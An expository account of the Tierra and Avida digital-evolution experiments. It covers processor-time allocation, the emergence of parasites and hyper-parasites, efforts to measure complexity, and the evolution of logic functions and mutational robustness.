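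In a soup of ancestors, a hundred births take about 81,300 executed instructions, during which about eight background flips occur. Roughly half of these hit the code of living organisms, and the rest land in free memory or unfinished offspring. Copying the 8,000 instructions for those hundred births produces between three and eight errors. Most newborns are therefore exact copies, but each turnover of a population of 375 produces several variants.

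A third source of variation is that processors occasionally carry out an instruction wrongly, for example by adding two instead of one. If this happens while an organism is measuring or copying itself, the offspring may differ from the mother even though no bit has flipped.

### How the allocation rule selects for size

Ray could set how the length of a slice depended on the size of the organism. The rule has one adjustable number, the slicer power *p*. An organism of length *L* gets a slice of

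*s* = *c* · *L*^*p*

instructions, where *c* is the same for every organism. With *p* = 0 all slices are equal. With *p* = 1 an organism twice as long gets a slice twice as long.

If copying costs about *k* instructions for each instruction copied, one reproduction costs *kL*. The number of reproductions that an organism completes per round of the queue is its slice divided by this cost:

*r* = *c* · *L*^*p* / (*kL*) = (*c*/*k*) · *L*^(*p* − 1)

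Organisms that copy equally efficiently have the same constants, so their reproduction rate is proportional to *L*^(*p* − 1). Shorter programs therefore reproduce faster when *p* is below 1, and longer ones do when *p* is above 1. At *p* = 1 length makes no difference, and Ray called this setting size-neutral.

A program of 45 instructions is a useful comparison with the ancestor because Ray studied a parasite of that length. The last column of the table uses the more exact instruction count of 10*L* + 13.

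| *p* | Slice of the 45 relative to the 80 | Reproduction rate of the 45 relative to the 80, at cost *kL* | The same, at cost 10*L* + 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

With equal slices, the shorter program reproduces about 1.8 times as fast, and at *p* = 1 the two are about equal.

*Selective pressures on genomes in molecular evolution* describes the same effect in another population of digital organisms. When the experimenters divided processor time evenly and rewarded only copying, the programs became shorter by losing code they didn't need.

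#### Where the approximation fails

The formula assumes that every organism executes the same number of instructions for each instruction it copies, but evolution can change that number. One 22-instruction program in Ray's collection executes 142 instructions for each copy after its first, while the ancestor's routine would need 233 at that length. Ray also found an 89-instruction program that needed about 40 percent more instructions than normal. Under equal slices, programs compete on the total number of instructions they execute per copy, so a longer program with an efficient loop can beat a shorter one with an inefficient loop.

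The 45-instruction parasite has no copying routine, so its rate of 1.8 holds only while another organism's copying routine is within reach of its search, and otherwise it cannot reproduce.

The slicer also measures the block of memory an organism occupies, which can be larger than its code. Ray found a program with 36 instructions that reserved 72 cells for each offspring. The run used slices equal to block size (*p* = 1), so the program received twice the processor time its code alone would have given it, without copying twice as many instructions.

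This setting was not neutral in practice. Standish, in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, reports that at *p* = 1 the organisms grew rapidly until one occupied more than half of the soup. It had no room for an offspring of its own size, and the run ended. The added length was mostly code with no function. Below about *p* = 0.9, programs became shorter.

Removing the penalty on length would explain why useless code survives, but not why programs keep growing. At *p* = 1, longer programs have a slight advantage because the fixed overhead of 13 instructions takes up a smaller share of their longer slices, but even an enormous program with the ancestor's routine would reproduce only 1.6 percent faster than the ancestor. Reserving spare memory gives a much larger advantage. Either advantage could have contributed to the growth Standish saw, and his experiments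 do not separate them.

### Who pays for a newborn's processor time

A mother builds an offspring during her own turns, which takes the ancestor 813 instructions. DIVIDE then gives the newborn its own processor and a place in the slicer's queue, so the offspring's turns are not taken from hers. With equal slices, it gets as much time per round as she does.

A newborn's processor time comes out of every existing organism's share. In a population of 375 with equal slices, one more birth reduces each existing organism's processor time by about 0.27 percent. The mother loses no more than any other organism, so nearly all of the newborn's time comes from the other 374.

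Once the soup is full, the reaper removes about one organism for each birth, if the organisms are similar in size. The number of shares of processor time therefore stays roughly constant. Each newborn's share replaces the share of the organism at the top of the reaper's queue, which may be unrelated to the mother.

A parent reserves a block of memory for its offspring by executing one instruction, whatever the block's size, although filling the block takes many more. When time slices are proportional to size, the size of this block also determines how much processor time the offspring will receive.

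Organisms in Tierra can't run out of processor time, because the slicer doesn't track how much each has used. A sterile program that loops without causing errors receives a full slice in every round until it reaches the top of the reaper's queue.

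## What evolved in Tierra

Ray expected to spend years redesigning his virtual computer before anything interesting evolved in it, but parasites appeared during the first night that the ancestor ran freely. In the history he later described, covering about a billion executed instructions, hosts then evolved resistance to parasites, parasites evolved ways around it, and hosts evolved to make the parasites' processors copy the hosts' code. The slicer allocated turns by the same rule throughout, but organisms spent more and more of their turns copying other organisms.

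### How one flipped bit produces a parasite

The ancestor marks places in its code with patterns of four digits. The pattern `1 1 0 0`, in cells 40 to 43, marks the start of its copying routine, and `1 1 1 0` marks the end of the whole program. The two differ only in their third digit, which for the copying routine is in cell 42. Ray showed that one flipped bit in that cell, which turns its 0 into a 1, leads to a parasite:

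1. A newborn with this error searches forward for the pattern that marks its end, and finds it in cells 40 to 43, about halfway through its code.
2. It calculates its length as 45 and reserves a block of 45 cells.
3. It calls the copying routine by searching for `1 1 0 0`. Its own code no longer contains that pattern, so its instruction pointer goes to the nearest one in range, which belongs to a neighbour.
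4. The neighbour's routine copies whatever the visitor's registers specify. They hold the visitor's address and the length 45, so the routine copies cells 0 to 44 of the visitor.
5. The offspring can measure itself, reserve memory and divide, but it has no copying routine. It reproduces by running a neighbour's, and so do its descendants.

Tierra's error rates give a rough idea of how long this parasite should take to appear. It requires an error in one particular bit of the ancestor's 400-bit code. Copying errors should change that bit once in every 5,000 to 12,500 births, or once every 4 to 10 million executed instructions. Background flips should change it in some living organism about once every 8 million instructions. Together, the two kinds of error should produce the parasite every 3 to 4.5 million instructions.

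According to Ray, parasites typically emerged within the first few million instructions. In a run that Standish examined in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, the first 45-instruction organism appeared after about 2 million. A parasite was therefore close to inevitable, but partly because the ancestor happened to use two patterns that differed by one bit.

### Resistant hosts and the parasites that got past them

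Some organisms with 79 instructions resist this parasite. Ray tested one type by placing a parasite between two of the resistant organisms in a soup. The parasite reproduced a little and then disappeared. When he repeated the test with the ancestor as host, the ancestor and the parasite both persisted indefinitely. In runs with mutation, organisms of length 79 sometimes dominated the soup for long periods, while parasites kept appearing and failing to spread.

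A parasite of 51 instructions did occasionally spread. It was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions in place of the one in cell 39. In a separate test, it coexisted with the resistant host. Fourteen other parasites of length 51 could not invade the same host, so the extra length alone was not the reason. Ray did not explain how the resistance worked or how the parasite evaded it, and he did not know where the seven instructions came from.

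### Hosts that capture processors

While a parasite uses another organism's routine, its instruction pointer is in code that it does not control. It gets the pointer back only if the routine ends by returning to the caller. Ray found an 80-instruction organism whose routine does not do so, and he called it a hyper-parasite. It differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions, and two of its changes explain what happens to a parasite. Its copying routine ends with a jump into its own reproduction code. It also measures itself again after every reproduction, whereas the ancestor does so only once. A parasite that calls the routine goes through the following sequence:

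1. The hyper-parasite's routine copies the parasite into the block that the parasite has reserved.
2. The pointer then jumps into the hyper-parasite's code, which executes DIVIDE and releases the parasite's offspring.
3. The pointer continues into the hyper-parasite's measuring code, which puts the hyper-parasite's address and length into the parasite's registers.
4. The pointer never leaves. From now on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

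The parasite reproduces once, and after that its processor makes copies of its host, the hyper-parasite. The parasite keeps its place in the slicer's queue and receives its turns as before, until the reaper removes it. If time slices are equal, a hyper-parasite that has captured one processor makes copies twice as fast as it would alone. An illustration in *hyper-parasites* (Ray, 1996) shows a hyper-parasite building two offspring at once, one with its own processor and one with the captured one.

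The ancestor uses 27 instructions to measure itself, so repeating the measurement for this defence would add only about 3 percent to the instructions executed for each copy. Hyper-parasites can also reproduce when no parasites are present, and they drove the parasites to extinction.

Tierra's rules don't prevent this capture. The rule against writing to another organism's memory protects the parasite's code, and the slicer gives the parasite's processor a full share of time, but neither determines which program that processor copies.

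### Social organisms and cheaters

After the parasites had gone, most organisms in the soup were close relatives with similar code. A type with 61 instructions then became common, although it could reproduce only next to others like itself. Like the hyper-parasites it descended from, it measures itself again after each reproduction, which requires returning its pointer to its first cell. To do this, it searches backward for a pattern that it carries at its own end. If the organism just before it in memory is of a similar type, the search finds the pattern at the end of that neighbour. The pointer then runs off the neighbour's end and reaches the first cell of the organism that started the search.

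Ray thought this arrangement evolved because it allowed shorter programs. The 61-instruction organisms are 24 percent shorter than the ancestor, partly because their patterns have three digits instead of four. Three digits allow eight patterns instead of sixteen, but borrowing a neighbour's pattern lets one pattern serve two purposes.

Ray called these organisms social, and in his 1993 essay he compared them with ants, bees and wasps, whose close relatedness favours cooperation. The comparison is loose, because a worker ant gives up much of her own reproduction to help her sisters, while an organism in Tierra loses nothing when another's pointer passes through its last few cells. The arrangement requires neighbours with similar code, which a population of relatives provides.

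A 27-instruction type, which Ray called a cheater, spread among the social organisms. When a cheater lies between two of them, a pointer passing from the end of one to the beginning of the next runs through the cheater first. The cheater's code puts the cheater's address and length into the registers, then sends the pointer into the next organism past its measuring code, so the processor copies the cheater. The social organisms were vulnerable because their pointers still crossed this gap to measure themselves after every reproduction, as the hyper-parasites had done to capture parasites, instead of measuring only at birth.

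The evidence for these types varies. Parasites appeared routinely, and the contests with the 79- and 51-instruction types directly tested resistance and its evasion. Readers can check how the hyper-parasites and cheaters worked by reading their code. But Ray described the succession as a single history and did not count how many other runs went through the same stages, so his account shows that such a succession can happen, but not that it usually does.

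### Experiments with mutation switched off

To study competition without evolution, Ray set the mutation rates to zero and filled the soup with organisms he had saved from earlier runs. Ray recalled that they evolved anyway at first. Parasites copy code inaccurately and move pieces of it from one organism to another, so some offspring differed from both organisms their code came from. He described this as a primitive kind of sex. Ray suspected that parasites could not distinguish the code of living organisms from that of unfinished offspring or dead organisms. In experiments with parasites, he therefore also required every organism to produce offspring identical to itself.

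Ray studied ecology in detail only in communities where the slicer setting favoured short programs. Under this setting, the 45-instruction parasite reproduces faster than the ancestor as long as it has hosts nearby. As parasites fill the soup, hosts become scarce, and more of the parasites' searches for a copying routine fail. Each failure is an error that moves the parasite up the reaper's queue, so parasites die sooner and the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall in turn, a pattern ecologists call a Lotka–Volterra cycle.

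#### Pairs of competing hosts

Ray also had a 79-instruction host compete with longer hosts, starting each contest with one organism of each type and no parasites.

| Length of the competitor | Outcome against the 79-instruction host |
|---|---|
| 80 or 81 | both persist, in a small cycle that repeats exactly |
| 82 | a stable cycle for about 4 million instructions, then irregular swings that favour neither |
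| 90 | irregular swings that favour the 79-instruction host |
| 93 | the longer type dies out after about 6 million instructions |
| 89, with an inefficient copying method | the longer type dies out in less than 1 million instructions |

Programs that executed fewer instructions per copy generally did better. With the ancestor's copying routine, a program of 79 instructions executes 803 for each copy, one of 80 executes 813, and one of 93 executes 943. The 89-instruction type lost faster than the 93-instruction type because it executed about 40 percent more instructions than normal for its length.

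It is less clear why the host of length 80 survived, since with equal slices of processor time it should reproduce about 1.2 percent more slowly. One possible reason is that 6 million executed instructions are too few to show which type eventually wins. A population of 375 turns over about 20 times in that period, so a 1.2 percent advantage compounds to only about 28 percent. But slow replacement would appear as a drift, and Ray saw a cycle that repeated exactly, which he did not explain.

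#### Adding a parasite to twenty hosts

In another experiment, Ray started with hosts of 20 different sizes. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he repeated the experiment with the 45-instruction parasite added, 15 host sizes survived, along with the parasite. Ray compared the parasite to a keystone species, one whose presence allows many others to persist.

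The comparison may be right, but he described only one community with the parasite and one without it. A simpler explanation is that the longer hosts were still dying out, but more slowly. Parasites use processor time that would otherwise go to hosts, so the hosts complete fewer generations in the same number of executed instructions. Continuing the runs until the number of sizes stopped falling could show whether the longer hosts persisted or just took longer to die out.

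#### Two halves of an organism

Ray also divided the ancestor's code between two organisms by hand. Both could measure themselves, but the 46-instruction organism lacked the copying routine, and the 64-instruction organism lacked the code that reserves memory and divides. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they both did, by running the parts of each other's code that they lacked. Ray did not know whether such a partnership had ever evolved by itself.

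### More copies from the same processor time

Tierra's organisms also became much more efficient. In later runs that favoured short programs, Ray compared eight mutation rates over 500 million executed instructions each. At the two highest rates, where mutations affected every organism or every second one in each generation, the community often died out. Programs shortened fastest, without that risk, when mutations affected one organism in four. At one in eight or one in sixteen, programs shortened more slowly, but more sizes coexisted and lasted longer. Many of the smaller programs were parasites.

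Ray then repeated the runs at one in four, changing only the starting number of the random number generator. Every run reached a minimum length and stayed there even if he let it continue much longer, but some stopped at 30 instructions, others at 27, and the best at 22. A population can evidently get stuck with a program that no small change improves, even though a shorter one exists. Because these runs differed only by chance, they are the best evidence from Tierra that shortening is repeatable but the final program depends on chance.

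The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy, and the 22-instruction organism executes 146, an improvement by a factor of 5.75. The shorter length accounts for a factor of about 3.6, and the rest comes from executing fewer instructions for each one copied.

An organism from another run, which lasted 15 billion instructions, had evolved a technique that programmers call unrolling the loop. The ancestor's loop copies one instruction, checks whether any remain and jumps back to the start. The evolved loop copies three instructions before it jumps back, so it does the check and the jump a third as often. It executes 18 instructions to copy three, or six for each instruction copied, compared with the ancestor's ten. Ray said no human would arrange the code that way, "unless perhaps very intoxicated", but he called the technique clever.

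This was the 36-instruction program that doubled its slice of processor time by reserving 72 cells for each offspring. Three of the 18 instructions in its loop compensated for the oversized block, which raised the number executed for each instruction copied from five to six. Because its slice was twice as large, this was equivalent to three at the ancestor's share of time. Selection had favoured both using less processor time per copy and obtaining more of it.

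### What happened in long runs

The slicer setting largely determined what evolved over hundreds of millions of instructions. Small parasites multiplied when it favoured short programs. When it favoured long ones, Ray usually saw lengths increase gradually and level off in the upper hundreds of instructions. In one run, however, they passed 23,000 and seemed likely to keep growing.

He studied the size-neutral setting most thoroughly, in runs of up to 2.86 billion instructions. He also let organisms search 10,000 cells for a pattern, so that large programs could evolve if their size brought an advantage. Programs 80 to 89 instructions long dominated for the first 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions, depending on the run. Programs roughly 400 to 800 instructions long then replaced them within 1 or 2 million instructions.

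These larger programs also had stable periods, in which one or two sizes dominated, separated by periods in which no size did. In the most chaotic of these, many organisms could reproduce, but none produced offspring that matched it even in length. Ray compared the pattern to punctuated equilibrium, the hypothesis that species change little for long periods and then change quickly, but the two are similar only in timing. Ray did not identify what triggered the sudden increase in length, and the size-neutral setting has the biases towards longer programs and larger memory blocks described earlier.

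#### Two communities that died out

Two of Ray's communities died shortly after their dominant programs grew from about 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. He had left the mutation rate unchanged while the average program became about ten times longer, and a longer program gives copying errors more places to occur. If an error occurs once in every *m* instructions copied, the chance of copying a program of length *L* without one is approximately

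(1 − 1/*m*)^*L*

At Tierra's usual rates, with *m* between 1,000 and 2,500, this gives:

| Program length | Copies without a copying error |
|---|---|
| 80 | 92 to 97 percent |
| 600 | 55 to 79 percent |
| 1,400 | 25 to 57 percent |

Some errors do no harm, so these figures overstate the damage from copying, but they leave out background flips and wrongly executed instructions. Ray thought it was probably difficult for any program that long to breed true. One of the communities ended with a few organisms whose offspring were all sterile. When those few died, presumably of accumulated mutations, nothing could replace them. A third community died after he raised the mutation rate sharply.

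Selection acted on how many offspring an organism was leaving at the time, and nothing in the system lowered the error rate as programs grew. A longer program could therefore spread for a while, even though its length would eventually make reliable reproduction impossible.

### Whether complexity kept growing

Ray's definition of life required open-ended evolution, and in 1991 he reported that Tierra had it. One run of 526 million instructions produced organisms of 366 different lengths, and one of 2.56 billion produced 1,180, although only about a quarter to a third of the lengths ever reached five individuals. Ray collected more than 29,000 different self-copying programs over several days of operation. But many different programs can do much the same thing, so these counts don't show whether the organisms became more complex.

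Standish tried to measure complexity directly. He counted how many programs of a given length behave in the same way. If *ω* is that number for a program of length *ℓ*, then its complexity, measured in instructions, is

*C* = *ℓ* − log₃₂ *ω*

The 32 is the number of instructions in Tierra's language. *C* ranges from zero, when every program of length *ℓ* behaves the same way, to *ℓ*, when only one program behaves that way and every instruction matters. A position that could hold any of the 32 instructions without affecting behaviour adds to a program's length but not to its complexity.

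To decide whether two programs behave the same way, Standish ran each in pairs with other organisms from the same run and compared the results. He could not test every possible program, so he estimated *ω* from variants that differed in a few instructions. Even this took nearly eight years of processor time, or about three months on a supercomputer with many processors.

He applied the method to a size-neutral run of 6 billion instructions and found 26 distinct types of behaviour. Six of them show the general pattern:

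| Length | First appeared, in millions of executed instructions | Complexity, in instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (the ancestor) | 0 | 70.0 |
| 45 | 2 | 36.8 |
| 150 | 55 | 62.9 |
| 236 | 359 | 63.8 |
| 397 | 3,321 | 34.3 |
| 38 | 5,104 | 26.2 |

Programs grew to as many as 526 instructions, but no type was more complex than the ancestor. The 397-instruction type was about five times as long as the ancestor and half as complex, so most of its code made no difference to its behaviour.

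The result depends on how one defines behaviour. Standish ran contests between two organisms at a time, but the social organisms interact in threes when a cheater is present. He argued that these three-way relationships still leave traces in the pairwise results. He also noted that this was a single run, not an especially long one, and that useful functions might take much longer to develop in the unused code.

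The slicer setting also affects complexity. Standish later scanned values of the slicer power *p* from 0.9 to 1, in runs of up to 10 billion instructions. The highest complexities appeared at about 0.95 to 0.96, where long programs are at a slight disadvantage. One organism in this range was nearly twice as complex as the ancestor, which shows that complexity in Tierra can rise. But of the four organisms in that run that exceeded the ancestor, three appeared within the first 50 million instructions. The fourth appeared at 4.1 billion, and only simple types originated after it. Standish called the work a small pilot study, without tests of statistical significance, and saw no sign of open-ended growth.

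The same study tested the objection that a closed simulation can never contain more information than it started with, because an ordinary random number generator is a short algorithm and an algorithm cannot create information. Standish replaced Tierra's generator with one that collects physical randomness from the computer's hardware. The best organisms were somewhat more complex, but he thought the difference was unlikely to be significant. In *Complexity of Networks (reprise)* (Standish, 2018), he reported no difference in outcome between random number generators.

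#### Complexity in the community

In *Evolution of Complexity*, Ray suggested that the community of organisms in Tierra arguably became more complex even though individuals generally did not. Standish tested a version of this idea by recording which types of organism used one another's patterns and how often. He compared these networks with shuffled versions, in which the same links connected types at random. Tierra's networks contained more information than the shuffled ones, typically by 15 to 30 standard deviations. The difference disappeared when he ignored how often each interaction occurred.

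The interactions were therefore organised, but they contained little information compared with the organisms. In each network, the interactions among about 100 types held 250 to 400 bits. A single type held 150 to 200 bits on average, so the types together held perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 bits. Organisation at a given time is also weaker evidence than continued growth.

By then, little of the original dispute remained. Ray himself had concluded that Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis" after a long period of adaptation. Standish wrote that Tierra and Avida produced a rich variety at first and then petered out. The remaining question was what would keep such a system evolving.

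### Organisms that could move between computers

Ray's answer was to give the organisms a more varied world. He argued in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) that nothing on a single computer could beat a program of 20 to 60 instructions that copied itself quickly, because a more complex program would take longer to copy and gain nothing in return. He proposed connecting copies of Tierra on thousands of volunteers' machines, where it would run in the background and use only spare processor time. Organisms would be able to exchange messages and send their code from one machine to another. They would still live inside virtual computers, and could move only among machines that ran Tierra.

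The supply of processor time would vary with people's habits. More would be free at night, and Ray imagined organisms migrating around the planet to stay on its dark side. Selection would then favour organisms that could detect where processor time was available and decide where to go.

An organism could sometimes get more processor time by moving to a machine with less free time, if fewer organisms were there to share it. Suppose one machine can execute 3 million of Tierra's instructions a minute and has 600 organisms, while another can execute 1 million and has 100. If each machine divided its time equally, a newcomer would get about 5,000 instructions a minute on the first and about 9,900 on the second. Ray expected this crowding to favour organisms that spread out across the network.

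He had already experimented with organisms that used several processors at once. In *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life* (Thearling and Ray, 1994), the starting organism had two threads, meaning two instruction pointers with a processor each. Each thread copied half of the program, which doubled the organism's rate of reproduction. Selection favored dividing the work because every additional thread brought additional processor time, and the organism's descendants evolved more threads until they reached the maximum allowed.

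The network version started with a larger organism. As Ray and Hart describe in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (1999), it had ten threads, two for reproduction and eight for sensing. Each sensing thread collected data about a different machine. According to Ray, the eight threads then compared their data, saved the best machine and examined another group. This process produced a recommendation about where to send the next offspring. Meanwhile, the two reproductive threads each copied half of the program.

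Ray hoped that evolution would produce new kinds of thread, much as animals evolved new kinds of cell. He counted two threads as different kinds if they executed different instructions, and checked whether the difference had a function. The original organism had two kinds. Some of its descendants had three, because the sensing work had split into at least two tasks performed by different threads. Ray saw this as a first sign that the network could produce the sort of complexity he wanted.

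The increase from two kinds of thread to three was modest for a project that aimed at a digital equivalent of the Cambrian explosion, the rapid appearance of many kinds of animal more than 500 million years ago. Standish described the team's success as mixed. Its organisms had kept their multiple threads under mutation instead of reverting to one, but the intended growth in complexity had not followed. *Evolution of Complexity* does not report how much processor time organisms gained by moving, so the increase is not evidence that they became better at finding it.

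## How Avida pays organisms in processor time

Organisms in Tierra could get extra processor time by reserving spare memory or by capturing a neighbour's instruction pointer. Avida gives an organism more processor time if it performs calculations that the experimenter chose to reward. Its designers prevented organisms from accessing one another's code. Researchers have used Avida for experiments with dozens of runs under identical conditions.

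### Private memory and a place on a grid

Each organism in Avida has its own memory. In the standard set-up, other organisms cannot read it, write to it or execute the code in it, whereas Tierra prevents only writing. Because an Avida organism cannot execute a neighbour's copying routine, parasites like those in Tierra cannot evolve.

The organisms live on a grid, with at most one in each cell. *Evolution of genome size in asexual populations* (2015) describes a common grid size of 60 by 60 cells, which holds up to 3,600 organisms. The grid wraps around at its edges, so every cell has eight neighbours.

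Avida has no reaper. An organism's offspring usually goes into the parent's own cell or one of the eight neighbouring cells, chosen at random, and replaces whatever was there. Even an organism with an excellent program can therefore die before it reproduces. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) describes this random removal as a form of genetic drift, which is change in a population through luck instead of selection. Local births also slow the spread of a successful type, because organisms in the middle of a patch mostly replace their own relatives. Experimenters can avoid this effect by letting offspring land anywhere.

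Avida organisms copy themselves much as Tierra's do. The usual language has 26 instructions (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015, *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*). One of them copies an instruction and moves on to the next position, which takes several instructions in Tierra.

### Merit and gestation time

How fast an organism reproduces depends largely on its merit and its gestation time. Merit sets how much processor time the organism receives relative to the others, and gestation time is the number of instructions it must execute to produce one offspring.

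Avida measures time in updates. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, define an update as the time in which the population executes an average of 30 instructions per organism. If an organism has merit *M* and the population's average merit is *M̄*, the organism executes about 30*M*/*M̄* instructions per update. Dividing by its gestation time *G* gives its rate of reproduction:

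*r* = 30*M* / (*M̄* · *G*)

At any moment, *M̄* is the same for every organism, so differences in reproduction rate depend only on *M*/*G*. This is an approximation, because it ignores the chance that a neighbour's offspring will replace the organism before it reproduces. It also counts offspring that copying errors have made sterile.

Suppose that the average organism needs 200 instructions to reproduce, and a mutation doubles one organism's merit but lengthens its gestation time by 10 percent, to 220. While the mutant is rare, the comparison is:

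| | Instructions per update | Gestation time | Updates per offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type | 30 | 200 | 6.7 |
| Mutant | 60 | 220 | 3.7 |

The mutant reproduces about 1.8 times (2/1.1) as fast as the original. But as it spreads, the average merit rises. Once every organism carries the mutation, each again executes 30 instructions per update and needs 7.3 updates to reproduce. The population reproduces more slowly than it did before the mutation appeared, because merit only divides up a fixed supply of processor time.

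Merit has two parts in the experiments that Lenski and colleagues ran. One is the length of the organism's code, and the other is a bonus for the calculations it performs:

*M* = length × bonus

The length term works like Tierra's size-neutral setting, so length alone makes little difference. An organism can still reproduce faster in two main ways. It can copy itself with fewer instructions, which LaBar and colleagues call optimization, or perform more of the rewarded calculations, which they call innovation.

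### The reward scheme

The calculations are logic functions. An organism reads numbers made of 32 binary digits, combines them and outputs the result. Avida compares the output with the correct answers and increases the organism's bonus if all 32 digits match one of them. It rewards each function only once in an organism's life.

Only one of the 26 instructions, called nand, performs logic. It compares two numbers digit by digit and gives 0 where both digits are 1, and 1 everywhere else. An organism has to build every other function from one or more nands. Lenski and colleagues doubled the reward for each additional nand a function requires. The table illustrates the nine functions with the inputs X = 1100 and Y = 1010.

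| Function | Output | Fewest nands needed | Bonus multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT X | 0011 | 1 | 2 |
| X NAND Y | 0111 | 1 | 2 |
| X AND Y | 1000 | 2 | 4 |
| X OR (NOT Y) | 1101 | 2 | 4 |
| X OR Y | 1110 | 3 | 8 |
| X AND (NOT Y) | 0100 | 3 | 8 |
| X NOR Y | 0001 | 4 | 16 |
| X XOR Y | 0110 | 4 | 16 |
| X EQU Y | 1001 | 5 | 32 |

The hardest function, EQU (short for "equals"), gives a 1 wherever the two inputs have the same digit. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions, and it could not copy itself.

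The rewards multiply, so an organism that performs all nine functions has a bonus of 2²⁵, or about 34 million. In a population of such organisms, a program of the same length that performed none would execute about one instruction every 1.1 million updates. The experiments lasted 100,000 updates, so that program would almost certainly never reproduce, even if its copying routine were perfect.

### How often the hardest function evolved

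Each run began with 3,600 identical organisms that could copy themselves but performed no logic functions. The ancestor had 50 instructions, but it needed only 15 to copy itself efficiently, and the other 35 did nothing. Its gestation time was 189, so a run lasted about 15,900 of the ancestor's generations. Copying produced an average of 0.225 mutations per offspring. No single mutation could give the ancestor even the simplest function.

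Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations that differed only in their random numbers. EQU evolved in 23 of them. They then changed the rewards and kept everything else the same:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations in which EQU evolved |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46 percent) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34 percent) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The 360 populations covered all 36 ways of leaving one or two of the eight simpler functions unrewarded, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once under every scheme, so no single simpler function or pair of them was indispensable. The lower percentage may be due to chance, since a drop at least this large would occur about 8 percent of the time if the missing rewards had no effect.

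The likely reason for the zero in the last row is that selection did not preserve the simpler functions when they appeared, so organisms had much less to build on. Chance is not a plausible explanation, and those populations did not fail because they tried fewer programs. They tested about 21.5 million different ones on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions brought rewards, because their programs tended to be shorter and reproduced sooner.

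### Steps that were harmful at first

Avida can record every organism's parent, so Lenski and colleagues could trace the line of descent from the ancestor to the first organism that performed EQU. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared after 111 births on this line in which the offspring's code differed from its parent's. Forty-five of these changes increased the rate of reproduction, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it.

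Most of the harmful steps slowed reproduction only slightly, but two cut its rate by more than half. One of them, step 110, destroyed the NAND function. Only two organisms ever had this version of the code, and a descendant of one acquired EQU at the next step.

The researchers tested whether the harmful mutation had contributed to EQU or had only happened to come just before a valuable one. When they reversed it in the first organism that performed EQU, the organism lost the function. The mutation was therefore necessary in that program, although it had been a serious handicap when it appeared.

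Under this reward scheme, an organism could quickly gain more than it had lost from such a setback. Losing NAND halved the organism's bonus. The next mutation multiplied the bonus by 32 for EQU but also destroyed AND, which divided it by 4. After both steps, the bonus was four times as large as before (½ × 32 ÷ 4 = 4).

EQU evolved in 23 populations. In five of them, the mutation just before the step that produced EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, reversing it destroyed EQU. Some populations therefore needed a harmful mutation immediately before EQU, but most did not. The test covers only that last preceding mutation, so it does not show how often earlier harmful mutations were necessary.

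EQU usually appeared through a single mutation, but it depended on many earlier ones. In the population studied most closely, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 particular instructions destroyed the function. Twenty-two of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. In the 23 populations, the parents of the first EQU organisms already performed between four and eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven.

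The number of steps to EQU ranged from 51 to 721, and the programs that first performed it had between 49 and 356 instructions. Of the 23 mutations that produced EQU, 20 destroyed at least one other function, and 20 would have reduced the organism's rate of reproduction if EQU had not been rewarded.

### When slower copying wins

The ratio *M*/*G* measures how fast an organism produces offspring, but not how many of them can reproduce in turn. At high mutation rates, this omission can reverse the outcome of a competition. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, give a simple model. If an organism produces offspring at speed σ and a fraction *Q* of them are viable, its lineage grows at a rate of σ*Q*. Suppose that copying introduces an average of μ mutations per offspring and that a fraction α of mutations are fatal. The viable fraction is then

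*Q* = e^(−αμ)

Wilke and Adami give the example of a fast type A (σ = 1.1, α = 0.4) and a slower but more robust type B (σ = 1, α = 0.2).

| Mutations per offspring (μ) | Growth of A | Growth of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

A wins when errors are rare, and B wins when μ exceeds about 0.48. In general, the critical mutation rate at which the advantage switches is

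μ* = ln(σ_A/σ_B) / (α_A − α_B)

A larger difference in speed raises this threshold, and a larger difference in robustness lowers it.

Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*, tested the prediction in Avida. They let each of 40 different ancestors evolve separately at two mutation rates, one four times the other. According to a later study that reused the organisms, the rates were 0.5 and 2 mutations per copy of the whole program, and the organisms evolved for 1,000 generations. In 12 of the 40 cases, the organism evolved at the low rate reproduced more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart from the high rate. The researchers then had equal numbers of the two types compete at several mutation rates.

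In all 12 pairs, the faster organism won when mutations were rare, and the slower one won when they were common enough. This was true even of two pairs in which the faster organism reproduced more than ten times as fast as its rival without mutations. Wilke, Wang and colleagues called this "survival of the flattest", after the picture of a landscape in which similar programs lie close together and height represents speed of reproduction. The faster organism is on a narrow peak, where a small change in the code greatly slows reproduction, while the slower one is on a lower but flatter hill.

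Organisms at high mutation rates became more robust even when program length was fixed, typically by giving up speed. Wilke and Adami suspected that redundancy and the loss of highly optimized functions contributed, but they did not understand well what made a program robust.

#### How reliable the threshold is

The original thresholds ranged from 0.88 to about 3.6 mutations per copy. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions with the same 12 pairs. They noticed that Avida assigns each organism a random initial fitness to stagger first access to processor time. The original study had used the same set of values for all the competitions within a pair. When Comas and colleagues kept those values, they obtained similar thresholds.

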